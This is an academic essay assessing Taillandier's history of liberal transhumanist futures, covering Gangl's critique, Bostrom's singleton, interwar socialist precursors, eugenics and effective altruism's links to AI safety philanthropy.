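Georg Gangl, who works on the theory of history, thinks the programme itself rests on a confusion. In the University of Oulu's *The Future Lasts Forever*, he objects to Simon and Tamm's statement that what has changed since the heyday of Western modernity is "the future". On the ordinary view, only the present can change, because the past is over and the future has yet to happen. Gangl argues that people's expectations have changed instead. He makes the same complaint about Simon and Tamm's suggestion that the future shapes the past and that people rewrite the past whenever they make a decision. He thinks people at most revise their *ideas* of the past, and he doubts that even these ideas depend on a view of the future as closely as Simon and Tamm maintain.

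Gangl thinks it is probably right that nobody could have a concept of history without some concept of the future to set against it, and he values the editors' scheme of transitions, practices and registers as a tool for studying what people expect. But he would call these expectations "imagined or anticipated futures". This is a fair criticism of the editors' wording but a weaker one of their definition, which already refers to "apprehensions" of the past and "anticipated" futures.

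Gangl's criticism hardly affects Taillandier's article. She studies conceptions of the future in sources going back to the 1960s, which is close to what Gangl thinks "historical futures" ought to mean, namely the ideas that people in the past had about the future. Simon and Tamm mention that sense in a footnote and call it narrow. The only phrase in her abstract open to the criticism is "unprecedented futures", if a reader takes it to describe what will happen rather than what people expect. If anyone builds a superintelligence, it will have causes, and Vinge lists some of them, from faster chips to competition between states. It would be cut off from the past only in the sense that people who knew all those causes still could not predict what it would do. Gangl's distinction therefore helps Taillandier, because it lets her locate the continuity in how the posthuman future comes about and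 the rupture in how much of it anyone can foresee.

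## The claim that these futures are liberal, and how scholars have used it

Taillandier connects her three liberal conceptions of historical agency with "the postwar crisis and remaking of liberalism's future". She doesn't explain the crisis in the article's abstract, but she most likely means a loss of confidence. Many nineteenth-century liberals had expected history to move in a liberal direction. Two world wars, a depression, fascism and the prestige of Soviet planning made that hard to believe, and after 1945 liberals needed new reasons to think free societies had a future.

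The titles of talks listed in Taillandier's CV hint at how she fits transhumanists into this setting. One from 2023 places American cryonicists in an age of "nuclear vulnerability", and others refer to "engineering spontaneous orders" and "containing superintelligence". The three futures can also be read as different responses to economic planning. Max More wanted people to be able to transform themselves without a planner's permission. Hayek's followers explained why planning would fail. Bostrom added up everyone's welfare, as a planner would, but included people who don't exist yet.

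### What "liberal" has to mean

Bell and Taillandier define liberals as people who put individual liberty first and accept capitalism. This definition easily fits Max More. It fits Miller and Drexler less well, since their case for markets in software did not rest on individual liberty. It hardly fits Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which adds up the happy lives that our supercluster could support and would reach the same total if everyone lived happily under a dictator.

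A looser definition, requiring only that individuals be the basic unit, would cover all three futures, since each starts from individuals' choices, knowledge or interests. It would still exclude some transhumanists. Haldane wrote a story in 1927 about humanity's descendants on Venus, a telepathic "super-organism" whose members, as Bell and Taillandier report, did not "regard the individual as an end in itself". But the looser definition would also admit every utilitarian, and many liberals would object to that. John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the postwar decades, rejected utilitarianism because it merges the interests of separate people into a single sum.

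Taillandier puts "liberal" in quotation marks in her abstract, and her doctoral thesis suggests a better way to understand the claim. She finds there that transhumanists "drew from, appropriated, and departed from" the usual liberal arguments, and in doing so redrew the boundaries of liberalism. On this reading, the claim is about where transhumanists got their arguments, which a historian can check. Max More drew on Hayek and the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Bostrom argues from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to value lives that may or may not come into existence. The claim would fail for a transhumanist of the period who owed little to liberal arguments of any kind.

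Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American novelist and futurologist who renamed himself FM-2030, comes close. He published his main essays in the United States in 1970 and 1973, well within Taillandier's period. According to Bell and Taillandier, he thought technology would make privacy, property and individual rights obsolete. He called it "primitive" to leave decisions about reproduction to individuals, and expected that automation might overcome capitalism. A libertarian reviewer complained of his "outdated socialist economic views".

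Esfandiary therefore meets neither half of Bell and Taillandier's definition, yet they use him, along with Huxley, to show how "liberal and technocratic" visions replaced socialist ones. They have some reason to, since he wanted to replace government with direct democracy through computer networks, and libertarians admired his hostility to the state. But these views make him more anti-state than liberal, so he is an awkward case for the thesis.

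### The socialists who came first

Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* raises a larger difficulty, because many of these futures are older than postwar liberalism. In *Daedalus* (1924), Haldane predicted that embryos would grow outside the womb. Five years later, Bernal imagined that people would live in unmodified bodies for their first 60 to 120 years and spend that time on "dancing, poetry and lovemaking". Surgeons would then replace their organs with mechanical parts and eventually connect their brains into a nearly immortal "multiple individual". Most people would move to colonies in hollowed-out asteroids, and Earth might become a zoo run so intelligently that the humans in it would not know they were on display.

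Haldane and Bernal looked to the Soviet Union as a model of a scientifically organised society, and hoped for a world government of experts. Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, rejected this and defended science as the work of free individuals against the Soviet idea of a science that served the revolution. He wanted education and the mass media to create a single world culture, but he thought settling other planets was a matter for the remote future, so the shift to liberalism did not at first make transhumanism more ambitious.

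Bernal called his second, mechanical stage of life the "chrysalis". Seventy years later, More urged extropians to "break out of the human chrysalis". The image is common, and More need not have taken it from Bernal, but they used it in opposite ways. Bernal's creature eventually joins a collective mind, while More's begins an "endless" process of becoming more individual.

Interwar socialists had already imagined artificial wombs, mechanical bodies, space colonies and linked minds. Postwar liberals therefore can't have invented that future, though they may have supplied a new account of who would bring it about. This narrows what postwar liberalism can explain, but it doesn't directly contradict Taillandier's 2021 article, which uses only sources from the 1960s onward.

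Bell and Taillandier find that socialist and liberal transhumanists alike give scientific or economic elites a vital role in deciding humanity's priorities. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way. In a paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, Bostrom wants institutions to ensure that "the right experts are selected, listened to, and understood". If both traditions rely on elites to lead, some of the historical agency that Taillandier called liberal in 2021 is not distinctively liberal. Bell and Taillandier's later essay therefore qualifies her thesis as well as extending the period it covers. More's self-experimenters are the clearest remaining case of liberal agency, although he too thought that economic success reflected moral superiority.

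### Bostrom's singleton

The claim that these futures are liberal is hardest to defend for the singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making entity at the highest level. A singleton could be, for example, a world state or a superintelligent AI system that enforces treaties between states.

Bostrom's case for something of this kind, as Bell and Taillandier reconstruct it, starts from existential risk. People have learned to cope with wars and natural disasters by trial and error, but nobody learns from a disaster that kills everyone. Markets won't supply enough protection, because measures that help humanity survive in the long run may earn nothing today. States compete, so none can be relied on to hold back a dangerous technology alone. Bostrom concludes that the world needs a much stronger capacity for global coordination. In 2002 he wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction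 overrides the usual moral prohibition on violating national sovereignty.

Bell and Taillandier interpret the singleton as a form of technocratic internationalism. Like other liberal transhumanists, Bostrom is not interested in deep institutional reform, and he does not want to abolish capitalism or dissolve existing states. But he shares the socialists' ambition to raise the whole species, and he would leave the task to an enlightened elite that eventually need not be human.

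The requirement that it serve "all the parties that have a say in its construction" could make such a ruler liberal, but that depends on who has a say. A few governments and companies could design a singleton that met this condition and ignored nearly everyone else. A liberal would also want to know how people could replace it if it governed badly. Bostrom could answer that people have no liberty if they are extinct. That is true, but the same argument would justify many kinds of ruler, including illiberal ones.

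In their paper, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also argue that anyone who dislikes large shifts in wealth and power should value continuity as superintelligence arrives. They suggest that preserving the present balance of power could make the transition more stable, and that people could share out the benefits afterwards. Bell and Taillandier consider this argument liberal in its commitments and conservative in its implications.

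Taillandier's companion chapter, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, uses "liberal" in a narrower sense that excludes libertarians and conservatives. If the lists in its abstract match in order, libertarians expect revolutionary change, liberals expect gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and conservatives want to reduce existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive. Bostrom's work on existential risk would then be conservative in the chapter and liberal in the article. The two labels are compatible, since a person can want to conserve a liberal order. But the narrower sense is more informative, because it separates people who quarrelled, such as the Extropians and the founders of the World Transhumanist Association.

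### A world without politics

Bell and Taillandier end by observing that most transhumanists have ultimately wanted a world "in which politics as we know it would no longer exist". In the futures transhumanists describe, there are no scarce resources left to fight over, individuals merge into a collective mind, or a superior species takes over from quarrelsome humans.

This is an odd ambition for liberals, who usually try to design institutions for people who will keep disagreeing about how to live. Such institutions would have little purpose in a world without conflict, so for some transhumanists, liberalism may describe the way to a posthuman future better than life in it. This is only partly true of More. He wanted to leave the state behind, but his space settlements were meant to let people live by different principles, so they would presumably still disagree.

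Some transhumanists have long resisted being classed with the libertarians. According to Bell and Taillandier, members of the World Transhumanist Association insisted their views were compatible with many kinds of politics and closer to secular humanism than to the "Californian spirit" of the Extropians. The sociologist James Hughes went further in a 2002 strategy document, quoted by Gleiberman (2023) in *Effective Altruism*. He wanted transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. Libertarians also had complaints, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticised "AI vanguardism" in a 2015 response to Bostrom's ideas about superintelligence.

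These replies, which predate Taillandier's article, challenge anyone who equates transhumanism with libertarianism. Taillandier doesn't, and her broad sense of "liberal" includes Hughes's social-democratic version. Sorgner's *Euro-Transhumanism* (2026) offers a more recent philosophical alternative, which its publisher contrasts with the "individualistic, technocratic focus of classic transhumanism". In describing the older movement this way, the publisher concedes much of what critics say about it.

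### Eugenics, capitalism and effective altruism

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres instead put eugenics at the centre of the history in their 2024 article on the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for transhumanism and six related movements. *Cosmos-Politanism* gives this approach some support, because eugenics survived the change from socialism to liberalism. Haldane and Huxley both advocated it while attacking Nazi race science, and Esfandiary proposed a programme of planned procreation under the United Nations without calling it eugenics.

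The politics of these proposals still differed. Bostrom rejected both socialist eugenic planning and a completely free market in reproduction. He would let parents choose their children's genetic traits, with the state subsidising beneficial choices and banning harmful ones. A history of eugenics can show that the aim of improving human heredity persisted, but it needs something like Taillandier's account of liberalism to explain why the decision moved from the state to parents, and why Bostrom then returned part of it to the state.

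Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, relates the movement to advanced capitalism instead. Gleiberman focuses more on the movement's influence on philanthropy, and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Effective altruists try to work out which donations and careers do the most good, and many are longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of people in the far future.

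Gleiberman's history has three stages. Transhumanists first dropped the Extropians' hostility to government, which had become a liability. They then presented their projects as humanitarian. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, for example, argued that curing ageing would save more lives than anything else, since over 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young. Finally, they turned from promises to warnings, and effective altruists took up Bostrom's argument about existential risk as longtermism. Gleiberman thinks the warnings protect the project from criticism, because the people who issue them still want the technology. Bostrom did say it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence.

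The continuity of people and arguments is well documented, but the term "Trojan horse" also implies a plan to deceive, and the evidence for that is weaker. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) offer a less conspiratorial explanation in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. They compare effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. For the AI safety case, Taillandier drew on 46 interviews from her earlier research and 15 new ones.

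One of their cases is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to the institute Yudkowsky helped found. He agreed with many of its most controversial views but doubted that its staff had the rare abilities they would need. His later organisation, Open Philanthropy, changed its position in 2015 after talking to researchers and investors, and gave the institute $14 million between 2016 and 2023. This looks more like Karnofsky changing his mind than carrying out a plan. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists' priorities changed through struggles between conflicting moral and economic expectations.

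Their interviews also support part of Gleiberman's case. A researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford described effective altruism as "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". Others worried about the speculative basis of longtermism, and one hoped it was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

Taillandier and colleagues find two opposing ideals among effective altruists. In one, individual donors and entrepreneurs look for breakthroughs and back their own judgement. In the other, experts measure and rank problems and direct money to the best solutions. This opposition closely resembles the conflict between the spontaneous and scalar futures, which suggests that Taillandier's distinction is useful for studying institutions as well as stories.

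### Reception

The 2021 article appears to have no published reviews, which is normal for a journal article. Taillandier cites it briefly in at least two later works. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier list it among works on how transhumanism relates to posthumanism, but refer readers to her doctoral thesis for the postwar history. Taillandier and colleagues cite it in connection with Yudkowsky's institute and the singularity. These self-citations show how she uses the article but not how much it has influenced other scholars. Citations of *Cosmos-Politanism* would not show that influence either, because it is mainly about world order and begins its history with interwar socialists.

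In the closing piece of the Historical Futures series, Simon and Tamm survey the findings of all the contributions. They call the future open because people contest it with many different historical futures. Taillandier's three partly conflicting futures are a good example. *Cosmos-Politanism* is less encouraging about the futures on offer, since Bell and Taillandier think that Bostrom's version largely reproduces the present international order. Both views can be right, because the future can be open even when one of the leading visions of it is unimaginative.

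More work on the liberalism thesis is on the way. Bell and Taillandier cite Bell's book *Transhumanism*, which they list as a 2025 Penguin title, on continuities within the movement. In September 2024, Taillandier had a handbook chapter, "Transhumanism as Ideology", forthcoming and an article on transhumanists' critique of the state under review. Her book's planned subtitle was *Liberalism, Transhumanism, and the Remaking of Nature*.
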